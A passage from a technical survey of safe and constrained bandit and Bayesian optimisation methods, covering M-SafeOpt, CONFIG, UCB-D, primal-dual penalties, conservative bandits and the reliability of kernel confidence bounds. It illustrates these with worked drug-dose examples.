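For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards and transitions linear in $d$ features, the main term of the regret bound becomes $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\xi$. The computing time is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the best earlier algorithm for this model allowed total violations of order $\sqrt{K}$ and needed computing time of order $K^H$, which is $10^{15}$ for 1,000 episodes of five steps.

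They list as an open question whether regret of order $\sqrt{K}/\xi$ can be reduced to $\sqrt{K}$. The three-action construction of Genalti and colleagues, also from 2025, appears to rule this out in general, because its lower bound has the margin in the denominator of the $\sqrt{T}$ term.

### One variable that controls safety

For functions described by a general kernel, neither shrinking nor mixing gives the learner a path on which every action is safe. Losalka and Scarlett use monotonicity to obtain such a path. They write an action as a pair $(s,x)$, where $s$ is a safety variable between 0 and 1, such as the scaled dose of one drug, and $x$ is everything else, such as a partner drug. In the convention used here, $g(s,x)$ falls as $s$ rises, so certifying a dose also certifies all lower doses with the same $x$. Monotonicity also rules out a second safe region beyond an unsafe stretch,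 which the ten-dose example had.

They also assume that $(0,x)$ is safe for every $x$. This gives the learner a safe starting point on every path, so the regret benchmark can be the best truly safe action instead of the best reachable one. This assumption is strong in a trial of two drugs, because the second drug on its own must be safe at every dose under consideration.

Losalka and Scarlett's first algorithm, M-SafeUCB, handles the case where one function determines both payoff and constraint, so payoff rises exactly as much as $g$ falls. The best action for each $x$ then lies on the safety limit. For each $x$, the algorithm finds the highest dose it can certify as safe, which is where the lower bound on $g$ equals $h$. Among these doses, it plays the one with the largest posterior standard deviation.

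The value of $g$ there lies between $h$ and $h + 2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$ (here $\beta_t$ is the full multiplier, without a square root). The loss is the amount by which $g$ exceeds $h$, so it is at most $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$, and regret is of order $\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$. The learner does not need to know how steep $g$ is. If $g$ is almost flat near the limit, stopping short loses almost no payoff, because the payoff is just as flat. Since the learner always plays the most uncertain edge, the same bound implies that it eventually locates the limit accurately for every $x$.

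### M-SafeOpt

When efficacy and tolerance are different functions, the best dose may lie below the limit, and the learner can miss a large gain in $f$ over a flat stretch of $g$. M-SafeOpt therefore uses two further constants from the earlier example of the flat limit: $f$ rises by at most $L_f$ per unit of $s$, and $g$ falls by at least $L_g'$. The learner uses $L_g'$ and the upper bound on $g$ at the certified edge to calculate the furthest dose that could still be safe, then uses $L_f$ to calculate the highest payoff that expanding that far could give.

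The learner compares these hopes with the highest lower bound on payoff among all certified actions, and applies two rules:

- It eliminates $x$ if neither the certified doses nor any further expansion could beat that value.
- It treats the edge at $x$ as a possible expander only if expansion could beat that value.

For example, take four partner drugs with $h = 50$, $L_f = 10$ efficacy points per mg and $L_g' = 4$ tolerance points per mg. Drug B has the highest lower bound on efficacy, at 55.

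| Partner drug | Certified edge | Upper bound on $g$ at the edge | Furthest dose that could be safe | Highest upper bound on $f$, certified doses | Upper bound on $f$ after expansion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 mg | 58 | 6 mg | 46 | 46 + 20 = 66 | Keep, may expand |
| B | 3 mg | 54 | 4 mg | 64 | 62 + 10 = 72 | Keep, may expand |
| C | 3 mg | 54 | 4 mg | 45 | 40 + 10 = 50 | Eliminate |
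| D | 5 mg | 52 | 5.5 mg | 60 | 48 + 5 = 53 | Keep, do not expand |

Drug D has a promising dose below its certified edge, so the learner may still test D but has no reason to look for its exact safety limit. SafeOpt would also explore the edges for C and D.

In each round, the candidates are the possible expanders and, for each remaining $x$, the certified dose with the highest upper bound on payoff. The acquisition function scores an expander by the larger of its confidence-interval half-widths for $f$ and $g$, and any other candidate by its half-width for $f$ alone. M-SafeOpt plays the candidate with the highest score. Elimination keeps this rule from being purely exploratory, because it has already removed every $x$ that the learner can show to be inferior.

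To bound the regret, consider a round in which the learner has not yet certified the best action $(s^*,x^*)$. The lower bound on $g$ at the edge for $x^*$ equals $h$, so the edge is at most $2\beta_t^g\sigma_{t-1}^g/L_g'$ away from $s^*$, and the payoff there is lower by at most

$$\frac{2L_f}{L_g'}\,\beta_t^g\sigma_{t-1}^g.$$

The width in this formula belongs to the edge for $x^*$, which the learner may not have played. But that edge is a candidate, and the learner chose the candidate with the largest half-width, so the action it did play is at least as uncertain. The rest of the regret is the difference between the edge for $x^*$ and the action played. Because the learner has not eliminated $x_t$, its optimistic payoff still matches the best guaranteed one, and this difference is also at most a multiple of the widths. Altogether,

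$$f(s^*,x^*) - f(s_t,x_t) \le \left(8 + \frac{6L_f}{L_g'}\right)\max\bigl\{\beta_t^g\sigma_{t-1}^g(s_t,x_t),\; \beta_t^f\sigma_{t-1}^f(s_t,x_t)\bigr\}.$$

Summing over rounds gives the theorem. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ have known bounds on their RKHS norms, that $s$ varies continuously, and that the assumptions about monotonicity, growth rates and safe starting points hold. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action is safe and

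$$R_T = O\left(\Bigl(1 + \frac{L_f}{L_g'}\Bigr)\Bigl(\beta_T^f\sqrt{\gamma_T^f} + \beta_T^g\sqrt{\gamma_T^g}\Bigr)\sqrt{T}\right).$$

Apart from the factor in front, this bound is the GP-UCB bound applied once to each function. Losalka and Scarlett note that, for Matérn kernels, the intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues again remove the restriction on smoothness. With the growth rates in the table, the constant in the bound on each round's regret is 23. If tolerance might fall by as little as 0.4 points per milligram, the constant would be 158.

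The learner certifies doses as safe using only monotonicity and the confidence bounds on $g$, so a wrong value of $L_f$ or $L_g'$ cannot make it take an unsafe action. At worst, it eliminates the best $x$ or stops expanding too soon, whereas an error in SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant can cause harm.

As with SafeOpt-MC, the comparison of widths depends on the units of $f$ and $g$. Multiplying the half-width for $g$ by $L_f/L_g'$ removes this dependence, as well as the factor $L_f/L_g'$ in the payoff term of the bound. Losalka and Scarlett still prefer the unweighted version in practice, because good estimates of the two constants may not be available.

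A variant of the algorithm looks for the best dose for every $x$, such as every age group. It never eliminates an $x$, and it judges expansion only against other doses for the same group. One theorem bounds the regret relative to the best dose for the group the learner chose. But a learner could do well on that measure by treating a single group for the whole trial, so a second theorem bounds the error of the recommended dose for the group where that error is largest. Both bounds have the same form as the one above.

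### Testing M-SafeOpt

Losalka and Scarlett compared M-SafeOpt with SafeOpt-MC and with PredVar, which always plays the most uncertain certified action. They let all three algorithms use monotonicity, set a constant multiplier of 3, and repeated each experiment five times. The readings contained no noise except in the pendulum problem.

The first experiment simulated a trial of two drugs on a grid of 200 × 200 dose combinations. Toxicity rose with both doses, while efficacy peaked at intermediate doses. The second used a standard test function with three local optima, one of them in the unsafe region, and the third used functions of three variables. In these experiments, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell towards zero. The average regret of the other two algorithms did not, because SafeOpt-MC kept exploring near the safety limit and PredVar explored the whole safe region. In the first two experiments,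 which also tested the variant for every $x$, SafeOpt-MC and PredVar did well at recommending a dose for each $x$. M-SafeOpt took no unsafe actions in the two-drug trial or with the first test function.

The simulated trial is easier than it sounds. Under the published formulas, the highest dose of the second drug alone has a toxicity of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit must be at least that high, since the zero dose of the first drug has to be safe for every dose of the second. Efficacy peaks at a combination with a toxicity of 0.73, well below the limit. The experiment therefore shows that M-SafeOpt avoids unnecessary expansion, but it doesn't test how well the algorithm approaches the limit when the best action lies there. The trial also has no noise, which removes the main difficulty with nearly flat constraints.

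The theorem guarantees little for runs like these. In the simulated trial, $L_f/L_g'$ is about 12, which makes the constant in the bound on each round's regret about 82. Efficacy never exceeds 0.38, so the bound is uninformative until the half-widths fall below 0.005.

In the pendulum problem, the only experiment with noisy readings, the learner chose a push at the start of each episode to swing a pendulum upright from a given angle. An episode was safe if the angular speed never exceeded 9. M-SafeOpt and SafeOpt-MC performed about equally well, and PredVar had higher regret. Elimination and selective expansion thus gave no visible advantage in this experiment.

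The main runs used the true growth rates, which Losalka and Scarlett computed from the test functions. A real learner would not know these rates, so they also ran the algorithm with wrong values, multiplying $L_f$ by a number $c$ and dividing $L_g'$ by it. Regret fell more slowly with $c = 2$ and $c = 5$, which keep the theorem valid. The theorem does not hold for $c = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, but the algorithm still found the optimum with these values, and regret could fall faster. Losalka and Scarlett attribute this to well-behaved test functions and warn that such values could make the learner discard the best region. Their implementation also reconsidered eliminated values of $x$ in every round, so it could reverse a mistaken elimination.

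## What changes when some violations are allowed

Shrinking, mixing and raising a dose gradually all start from an action that the learner knows to be safe. Without one, a learner cannot guarantee that every action will be safe, but it can aim for a weaker requirement that allows unsafe actions as long as the total amount by which it breaks the constraint grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the two-world example, such a learner tries the doubtful action and finds out whether it is safe.

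### Two ways to add up violations

An action $x$ falls short of the threshold by $h - g(x)$, which is negative if the action is safe with room to spare. Write $[a]_+$ for the larger of $a$ and 0. The long-run violation can then mean either of two totals:

$$V_T^{\text{net}} = \Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(h - g(x_t)\bigr)\Bigr]_+, \qquad V_T^{+} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[h - g(x_t)\bigr]_+.$$

In the net total, safe rounds offset unsafe ones. The positive total counts only the shortfalls. For four patients and a threshold of 50, the two totals could be:

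| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance $g(x_t)$ | 60 | 40 | 55 | 45 | |
| Shortfall, with cancellation | −10 | 10 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shortfall, positive part only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Papers name these totals differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) calls the net total "soft" violation and the positive total "hard" violation. Bollini and colleagues use "soft" for the positive total and "hard" for safety in every round.

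Neither total measures how many rounds were unsafe. A positive total of 1,000 over a million rounds could come from a thousand rounds with a shortfall of 1 each, or from all million rounds with a shortfall of 0.001 each.

### Treating doubtful actions as allowed

A safe learner takes an action only if the lower confidence bound on $g$ reaches $h$. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions*, use the upper bound instead. In each round, their algorithm, CONFIG, does the following:

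1. It keeps every action whose upper confidence bound on $g$ is at least $h$. These actions form the optimistic set.
2. Within this set, it takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound on the payoff $f$.
3. It observes noisy readings of $f$ and $g$ there and updates both GPs.

The proof needs only two short steps. Suppose all the confidence intervals hold, and let $w_t^f(x)$ and $w_t^g(x)$ be their half-widths. As with ROFUL's proposals, the best safe action $x^*$ is always among the candidates, so the usual GP-UCB comparison gives

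$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le 2w_t^f(x_t).$$

The action taken also has an upper bound on $g$ of at least $h$, and the true value lies at most one full interval width below that bound. Hence

$$h - g(x_t) \le 2w_t^g(x_t).$$

Both widths are evaluated at the action the learner took, so their sums over all rounds are sub-linear whenever GP-UCB's regret bound is. The argument does not require a seed set or a chain of certified neighbours, and the benchmark is the best truly safe action, wherever it lies.

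In the ten-dose trial, a safe learner that starts at 1 mg never gets past 4 mg. Suppose instead that an optimistic doctor knows the efficacy of each dose but nothing about tolerance, and treats the doses as unrelated. Readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and she uses intervals of three standard errors. She starts with 10 mg, which has the highest efficacy. Its true tolerance is 40, so if the readings are typical, its upper bound after $n$ patients is $40 + 15/\sqrt{n}$. This falls below 50 after three patients, so she moves to 9 mg, the best safe dose, and stays there. The total positive violation is 30, however many patients follow, and she never tests the unsafe doses of 5 and 6 mg.

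Doses that are only slightly unsafe cause a larger total, because it takes longer to rule them out:

| True tolerance | Shortfall per patient | Patients before exclusion | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 49 | 1 | 226 | 226 |
| 49.9 | 0.1 | about 22,500 | about 2,250 |

A dose with shortfall $\epsilon$ goes to about $225/\epsilon^2$ patients, or to all $T$ if the trial ends first. The total violation is largest, at $15\sqrt{T}$, when $\epsilon = 15/\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 patients, this worst case is a shortfall of 0.15 points. All 10,000 then receive an unsafe dose, but the total violation is only 1,500.

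This also explains why an almost flat limit no longer prevents learning. The learner still needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ readings to tell $h + \epsilon$ from $h - \epsilon$, but it can use the action in the meantime, and if the action is unsafe, it violates the limit by only $\epsilon$ per round.

### The size of the guarantee

Xu and colleagues assume that $f$ and each constraint function have known bounds on their RKHS norms, that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and that at least one safe action exists. With probability at least $1-\delta$, CONFIG then satisfies

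$$R_T \le 4\beta_T^f\sqrt{(T+2)\gamma_T^f}, \qquad V_T^{+} \le 4\beta_T^g\sqrt{(T+2)\gamma_T^g},$$

where $\beta_T^f$ and $\beta_T^g$ are Chowdhury and Gopalan's multipliers, with the failure probability split among the functions. Regret is of the same order as in the unconstrained problem, and the bound contains no safety margin in a denominator. For the squared exponential kernel, both totals grow like $(\log T)^{d+1}\sqrt{T}$. For Matérn kernels, the proof requires $\nu > d/2$, as Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound does.

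Unsafe actions may have a higher reward than $x^*$, so their regret can be negative and offset positive regret in other rounds. Xu and colleagues therefore prove the same regret bound for the sum of positive regrets alone. The average of positive regret plus violation then tends to zero, so at least one action taken was both nearly optimal and nearly safe.

The theorem guarantees very little in short runs. With one constraint, a norm bound of 3, noise with standard deviation 0.1, $\delta = 0.01$ and the illustrative information gains used earlier, the bound on average violation is 3.0 prior standard deviations after 500 rounds and 0.38 after 50,000. A function with norm 3 never falls below $-3$, so when $h = 0$ the violation cannot exceed 3 and the bound after 500 rounds rules nothing out. A single early round can also be badly unsafe, because the intervals are widest at the start.

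Xu and colleagues report competitive results on functions drawn from GPs, artificial test problems and a building controller, where the learner minimised energy use while keeping occupants comfortable. *What price to pay?* (2025) uses CONFIG to tune another building controller, partly because the method has no penalty weight or step size to set.

### Measuring only one function at a time

Sometimes the learner can measure payoff and constraint in separate experiments. For this setting, *Optimistic Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Nguyen, Chew and colleagues, 2024) proposes UCB-D, which chooses the action in almost the same way as CONFIG and adds a rule for choosing which function to measure. The rule compares the full width of the payoff interval at that action with the largest possible constraint shortfall there, which is $h$ minus the lower bound on $g$. UCB-D measures the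 payoff if the width is larger and the constraint if the shortfall is larger.

Suppose the efficacy interval at a proposed dose is 6 points wide, and the lower bound on tolerance is 42, with a threshold of 50. Tolerance could fall short by 8 points, which is more than the width of the efficacy interval, so the learner measures tolerance. If further readings raise the lower bound to 46, the possible shortfall is only 4 points, and the learner measures efficacy instead.

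The larger quantity bounds both the regret and the violation of the round, and it is never more than the interval width of the function that the learner measures. That measurement narrows the interval, so the usual sum applies even though the other function gets no reading. Nguyen and colleagues work with a finite set of actions and functions drawn from known GPs. They define the loss of a round as the larger of its positive regret and its worst violation. With $q$ functions in total, including the payoff, the sum of these losses over $T$ measurements is at most

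$$\sqrt{q\,T\,\beta_T \max_j C_j\gamma_{j,T}},$$

where $j$ runs over the functions and $C_j$ is a constant that depends on the noise. As with SafeOpt-MC, the comparison depends on the units of the functions.

In a two-dimensional test problem whose optimum lay well inside the safe region, UCB-D used more than 70% of its 60 measurements on the payoff. When two constraints were active at the optimum, it divided its measurements roughly equally among the three functions. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned a gas compressor, a superconducting chip with 11 design variables and an image classifier that had to recognise at least half the examples in each of ten classes. On these three problems, UCB-D and a version that measures all functions together found good designs with fewer measurements than the other methods.

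Throughout each search, those experiments scored the design that the method would currently recommend and averaged the scores over ten runs. They show that optimism finds good solutions, but they don't measure how much the search violated the constraints.

### When no safe action exists

Requiring a seed set means assuming that the problem has a safe solution. In practice, an engineer may set limits that no controller can meet. CONFIG detects this when the upper confidence bound on some constraint function is below its threshold for every action. If the intervals hold, no action can then satisfy that constraint, so the problem is infeasible. With several constraints, the learner can also conclude this if no action passes all the optimistic tests at once. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, CONFIG never declares a feasible problem infeasible.

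For a single constraint, the violation bound also limits how long it can take to detect infeasibility. If every action falls short by at least $\epsilon$, each round adds at least $\epsilon$ to the total violation. The bound on $V_T^+$ holds as long as the optimistic set is not empty, so CONFIG must declare the problem infeasible before $\epsilon T$ exceeds that bound. In a trial of ten unrelated doses that all have a tolerance of 49, the doctor from the earlier example would need 226 patients per dose, or 2,260 in total. If the doses all had a tolerance of 40, thirty patients in total would be enough. In both cases, every patient receives an unsafe dose because all ten doses are unsafe.

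### Putting a price on violations

Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, bound the net total with a primal-dual method. Instead of excluding actions, the learner charges a price $\phi_t$ for each unit of shortfall and adjusts the price as it goes. Let $\hat f_t$ and $\hat g_t$ be the upper confidence bounds, cut off at the known ranges of the functions. In each round the learner takes the action that maximises

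$$\hat f_t(x) + \phi_t\bigl(\hat g_t(x) - h\bigr)$$

and then updates the price to

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \frac{h - \hat g_t(x_t)}{V},$$

cut off at 0 and at a maximum $\rho$. The constant $V$ controls the step size. An apparent violation raises the price, which makes risky actions less attractive in the next round. A safe action lowers it again.

The ten-dose trial shows what this does even when the learner knows both functions exactly. With $V = 100$, the penalty weight starts at zero. The highest dose, 10 mg, gives a reward of 73 but violates the safety constraint by 10 points, while 9 mg gives 70 and meets the constraint with 2 points to spare. The learner chooses 10 mg while the penalty weight is below 0.25. Three patients at 10 mg raise the weight to 0.30, and three at 9 mg lower it to 0.24. The learner then repeats a cycle of one patient at 10 mg and five at 9 mg.

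After 1,002 patients, 169 have received the unsafe dose. The net violation is 24 points, but the positive violation is 1,690 and grows linearly. An optimistic learner with the same knowledge would give everyone 9 mg and have no violations.

This cycle is optimal when violations are measured by their net total. Zhou and Ji compare the learner with the best probability distribution over actions whose average constraint value reaches $h$. Here that distribution gives 10 mg with probability 1/6 and 9 mg otherwise, for an average efficacy of 70.5. Xu and colleagues object that a guarantee on the net total does not rule out a learner that alternates between severe violations and very safe actions.

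### Why the price controls both totals

Let $G$ bound the size of $g(x) - h$, and set $V = G\sqrt{T}/\rho$. Zhou and Ji prove that, with high probability, every fixed price $\phi$ between 0 and $\rho$ satisfies

$$R_T + \phi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(h - g(x_t)\bigr) \le W_T(\phi) + \frac{G\sqrt{T}}{2}\Bigl(\rho + \frac{\phi^2}{\rho}\Bigr),$$

where $W_T(\phi)$ is the sum of the payoff interval widths plus $\phi$ times the sum of the constraint interval widths. Setting $\phi = 0$ bounds the regret. Setting $\phi = \rho$ bounds regret plus $\rho$ times the net violation, but this is not yet a bound on the violation, because regret may be negative.

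The last step of the proof bounds how much violating the constraint can increase the payoff. In the dose trial, lowering the required average tolerance by one point raises the best average efficacy by at most 0.25. If $\phi^*$ is the corresponding maximum gain per unit of relaxation in general, regret is at least $-\phi^* V_T^{\text{net}}$. Choosing $\rho$ to be at least $2\phi^*$ therefore makes the penalty for violation outweigh any gain from it, and the net total violation is at most $2/\rho$ times the right-hand side.

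The learner has to know how large $\rho$ must be. Zhou and Ji assume Slater's condition, that some distribution over actions has an average constraint value of at least $h + \tau$, with $\tau > 0$. If payoffs lie between $-B$ and $B$, then $\phi^* \le 2B/\tau$ and $\rho = 4B/\tau$ is large enough. The learner therefore needs a lower bound on the slack $\tau$, but not knowledge of which actions provide it. For a fixed slack, regret and net violation are both of order $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is the larger information gain of the two functions. The regret bound also has a term of order $BG\sqrt{T}/\tau$, which CONFIG's bound does not have.

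If the slack $\tau$ is known, the learner can bring the net violation to zero by raising the threshold to $h + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon \le \tau/2$, and applying the same method. If the net violation of the stricter constraint is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, then setting $\epsilon = C/\sqrt{T}$ leaves no net violation of the original one. The stricter threshold reduces the payoff by at most $2B\epsilon T/\tau$, which is again of order $\sqrt{T}$, as can be shown by mixing the best distribution with the one that has slack.

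For example, let $B = 1$, $\tau = 0.2$ and $C = 5$. In a run of 10,000 rounds, $\epsilon$ is 0.05 and the extra regret is at most 0.5 per round. In a run of a million rounds, $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and the extra regret is at most 0.05 per round. In runs shorter than 2,500 rounds, the required $\epsilon$ is more than half the slack, so the guarantee does not apply. Even when the guarantee applies, individual rounds can be unsafe.

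### Experiments with the primal-dual method

Zhou and Ji compared three versions of their algorithm, with different exploration rules, against StageOpt and SGP-UCB. On random functions over 100 points, their versions had similar or lower regret and took at most five unsafe actions in 10,000 rounds. On readings from 41 light sensors, the version with confidence bounds took no unsafe actions, and a randomised version averaged 38 in 1,000 rounds. On financial data with occasional extreme values, which break the theorem's noise assumption, these two versions averaged 47 and 21 unsafe actions respectively in 10,000 rounds.

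The sensor problem is an easy test for a method that tolerates violations, because its constraint required the payoff to reach at least half its maximum. Every unsafe action therefore had a low payoff, and the learner would have avoided it even without a penalty for violations.

### Penalties that never fall

Wei and colleagues change how the penalty weight is updated in order to control the sum of the positive violations. In their reinforcement learning algorithm, only violations raise the weight, safe rounds never lower it, and its minimum rises with the number of episodes. A run of cautious actions therefore cannot offset a later violation. The learner explores risky actions early, while the weight is still low.

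The guarantees require at least one safe action in every state, but the learner need not know which action is safe. Rewards and transitions are linear in known features, while the constraint may come from an RKHS. Over $K$ episodes, regret is of order $\sqrt{K}$ and positive violation is of order $\gamma_K\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. Both quantities have lower bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$, so the dependence on $K$ cannot improve much when $\gamma_K$ grows only logarithmically.

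Recent papers have extended the optimistic approach. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to problems with several payoffs. For finite lists of actions, Genalti and colleagues obtain sub-linear regret and violation even if an adversary chooses the payoffs, as long as the constraint readings come from fixed distributions. Bollini and colleagues obtain rates of order $\sqrt{T}$ for both regret and violation with an algorithm that, with high probability, makes the same sequence of decisions when the experiment is repeated.

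The last two results use the positive total but apply it to the average constraint value of the learner's random choice in each round. Under this definition, a doctor who gives 10 mg with probability 1/6 and 9 mg otherwise has no violation.

### Conservative bandits

A company that tests new sales strategies may have no separate safety function. It wants to avoid earning much less than it would have earned with its existing strategy. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require its accumulated revenue to stay above a baseline at all times. With baseline actions $b_s$ and a tolerated loss of a fraction $\alpha$, the constraint is

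$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} f(x_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} f(b_s) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the existing strategy earns 100 a day and $\alpha = 0.1$, each day the company uses it adds 10 to a safety budget. A day on a new strategy that might earn nothing could use up 90 of that budget. After nine days on the existing strategy, the company can try the new one for a day, because even if it earns nothing, the ten-day total will be 900, exactly 90% of the baseline.

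*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual algorithm. An ordinary bandit method proposes an action, and the learner takes it only if the budget would cover its estimated worst case. Otherwise the learner plays the baseline. When actions affect future states, the learner has to be more careful, because a bad policy may lead to a state from which even the baseline performs poorly.

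The constraint matters mainly in the early rounds. If the ordinary method has regret of at most $C\sqrt{t}$ and the baseline earns $m$ per round, the allowance of $\alpha m t$ exceeds that regret after about $(C/(\alpha m))^2$ rounds. With $C = 200$, $m = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 400 rounds. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that their algorithm for random payoffs is almost optimal. The constraint appears to add more regret when an adversary chooses the payoffs.

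*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a fixed starting reserve to the budget. With a reserve of 90, the company could try the new strategy on the first day. Past sales data improve its estimates but do not add to the reserve.

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) instead require every action to earn at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline, so the learner cannot save up reward from earlier rounds. This is every-round safety again, with the payoff as the constraint function and the baseline as a known safe action. Under this rule, the company in the example could never try a strategy that might earn nothing.

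### Choosing a requirement

The net total suits constraints where savings in one round can offset overuse later, such as limits on battery use or average running cost. Zhou and Ji mention energy use in wireless networks and delays in cloud computing, where an operator may accept that 5% of jobs take too long. For cloud delays, $g(x)$ should be the probability that a job finishes in time, with $h = 0.95$. If $g$ measured the delay itself, a few very fast jobs could offset many slow ones.

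If safe rounds cannot compensate for unsafe ones, but small violations do little harm, the positive total is a better measure. For example, a comfortable day in an office does not undo the previous day's cold. An engineer who can specify an acceptable total may want a fixed budget instead of a bound on the growth rate. *VABO* (2021) tunes a simulated cooling system while keeping violations within a prescribed budget, with high probability.

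When running a computer simulation or tuning an image classifier, a violation may only waste a run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* distinguishes this kind of constrained optimisation, which explicitly permits violations during the search, from safe optimisation. An optimistic method is a natural choice when violations are allowed, because the search can cross unsafe regions.

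None of these totals is suitable when one violation can cause irreversible harm. If a drone crashes on its first flight, a thousand safe flights afterwards would not undo the damage, and a patient who suffers organ damage is not helped by other patients tolerating the drug well. The optimistic doctor found the best dose after only three unsafe treatments, but her method chose the most toxic dose on the list for her first patient.

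## Whether the confidence bounds can be trusted

A drone that must never crash needs safety in every round. The kernel-based theorems that guarantee this rely on confidence intervals that contain the true functions. To compute these intervals, the user must supply a kernel with its length-scale, a noise level and, unless the functions are random draws from the GP, a bound $B$ on the RKHS norm. SafeOpt and StageOpt also need a Lipschitz constant. If one of these inputs is wrong, the real chance of an unsafe action can be far higher than the $\delta$ in the theorem.

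### What a wrong input does

If the length-scale is too long, the confidence bounds can be too narrow. In the earlier SafeOpt example, one action was known to clear the threshold by one prior standard deviation. With a multiplier of 3 and a length-scale of 2 mg, the learner could certify doses up to 0.65 mg away. Under that length-scale, the furthest of these doses has a 0.13% probability of being unsafe. If the correct length-scale is 0.5 mg, the correlation over that distance is 0.43 instead of 0.95, and the probability is 32%.

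If the learner underestimates the noise, its confidence intervals are too narrow. Suppose the true standard deviation is three times the assumed one. After many readings at one dose, an interval meant to extend three standard deviations on each side of the estimate extends only one, and its lower end is above the true value about 16% of the time.

In the ten-dose trial, tolerance falls by 16 points between 4 and 5 mg. A learner that uses $L = 12$ and is given the tolerance of 64 at 4 mg will certify 5 mg, because $64 - 12 = 52$ is above the threshold of 50. The true tolerance at 5 mg is 48. A norm bound $B$ that is too low has a similar effect, because it narrows the intervals for all actions.

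The regret guarantee fails for the same reason. GP-UCB's proof requires the upper confidence bound at the best action to be at least that action's true payoff. If the interval is too narrow, a few unlucky readings can push the best action's upper bound below the payoff of a worse action. The learner may then stop choosing the best action and never collect the readings that would correct the mistake, so it loses a constant amount in every later round. Safe algorithms use one failure probability $\delta$ for the intervals of both functions, and if either function falls outside its intervals, their theorems guarantee neither safety nor low regret.

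Overly cautious assumptions also increase regret. Doubling the assumed noise level roughly quadruples the number of readings needed for a given interval width. Halving the assumed length-scale halves the distance over which one reading can certify other actions. Overestimating $B$ only slows learning when there is no safety constraint, but with one it can permanently leave the best action outside the reachable set, which makes regret against that action linear.

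### When a multiplier of 2 or 3 is enough

Researchers rarely compute the multiplier from the theorem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, list published versions of SafeOpt that use constants of 2, 3 and 4 instead. To their knowledge, every implementation up to then had used a heuristic like this.

Whether a constant is large enough depends mostly on $B$. Take noise with standard deviation 0.1, an information gain of 20 and $\delta = 0.01$, split equally between payoff and constraint. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives

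$$B + 0.1\sqrt{2\,(20 + 1 + \log 200)} \approx B + 0.73.$$

The multiplier is about 1.7 for $B = 1$ and 5.7 for $B = 5$, so the theorem covers a constant of 2 or 3 only when $B = 1$. Even then, a constant of 2 is large enough only until the information gain reaches about 44.

The larger multiplier slows the learner. From an action known to clear the threshold by half a prior standard deviation, the learner can certify other actions up to 0.28 length-scales away with a multiplier of 1.7, but only up to 0.09 with a multiplier of 5.7. Regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ that are proportional to the multiplier become 3.3 times as large, so guaranteeing the same average regret takes about eleven times as many rounds.

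This calculation has a condition that is easy to miss. The formula requires the GP's regularisation parameter to be at least 1. Users usually set it to the noise variance itself, which here is 0.01. Fiedler and colleagues recovered a bound from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori that allows smaller values, but it divides the noise term by the square root of the regularisation parameter. With the information gain still at 20 for comparison, the multipliers are:

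| Norm bound $B$ | Regularisation 1 | Regularisation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 12.1 |

A multiplier of 2 or 3 is too small for either norm in the last column. The larger multipliers there do not necessarily give wider intervals, because lower regularisation also reduces the posterior standard deviation. For example, after one reading at an action with $B = 1$, the half-width at that action is 1.2 with regularisation 1 and 0.8 with regularisation 0.01. A multiplier copied from a paper is therefore meaningless without the regularisation used with it.

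### Why readings cannot bound the norm

The obvious remedy is to estimate $B$ from data. Among all functions that pass through a set of noise-free readings, the GP's posterior mean has the smallest norm, so its norm, though easy to compute, can only underestimate that of the true function. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) starts from this fact.

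A narrow dip between two readings shows how large the error can be. Suppose $g$ is exactly 1 at 3 mg and at 4 mg, the threshold is 0, and the kernel is squared exponential with a length-scale of 2 mg. The smoothest function through both readings has norm 1.03. At 3.5 mg it predicts a value of 1.03 as well, and the standard deviation left there is only 0.044. Another function passes through the same two readings but falls to 0 at 3.5 mg. By the formula for the possible values of $g$ given earlier, its norm is

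$$\sqrt{1.03^2 + \left(\frac{1.03}{0.044}\right)^2} \approx 23.$$

The readings fit both functions perfectly. More readings would rule out this dip but still allow narrower ones with larger norms, so no finite number of readings gives an upper bound on $B$ without a further assumption.

A safe learner is worse off because it can't take readings where the function is likely to be roughest. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, illustrate this with a system whose distance from equilibrium is multiplied by a number $a$ at each step. The system settles down when $a = 0.9999$ but drifts away exponentially when $a = 1.0001$. Performance may therefore vary gently over the whole safe region and collapse just outside it.

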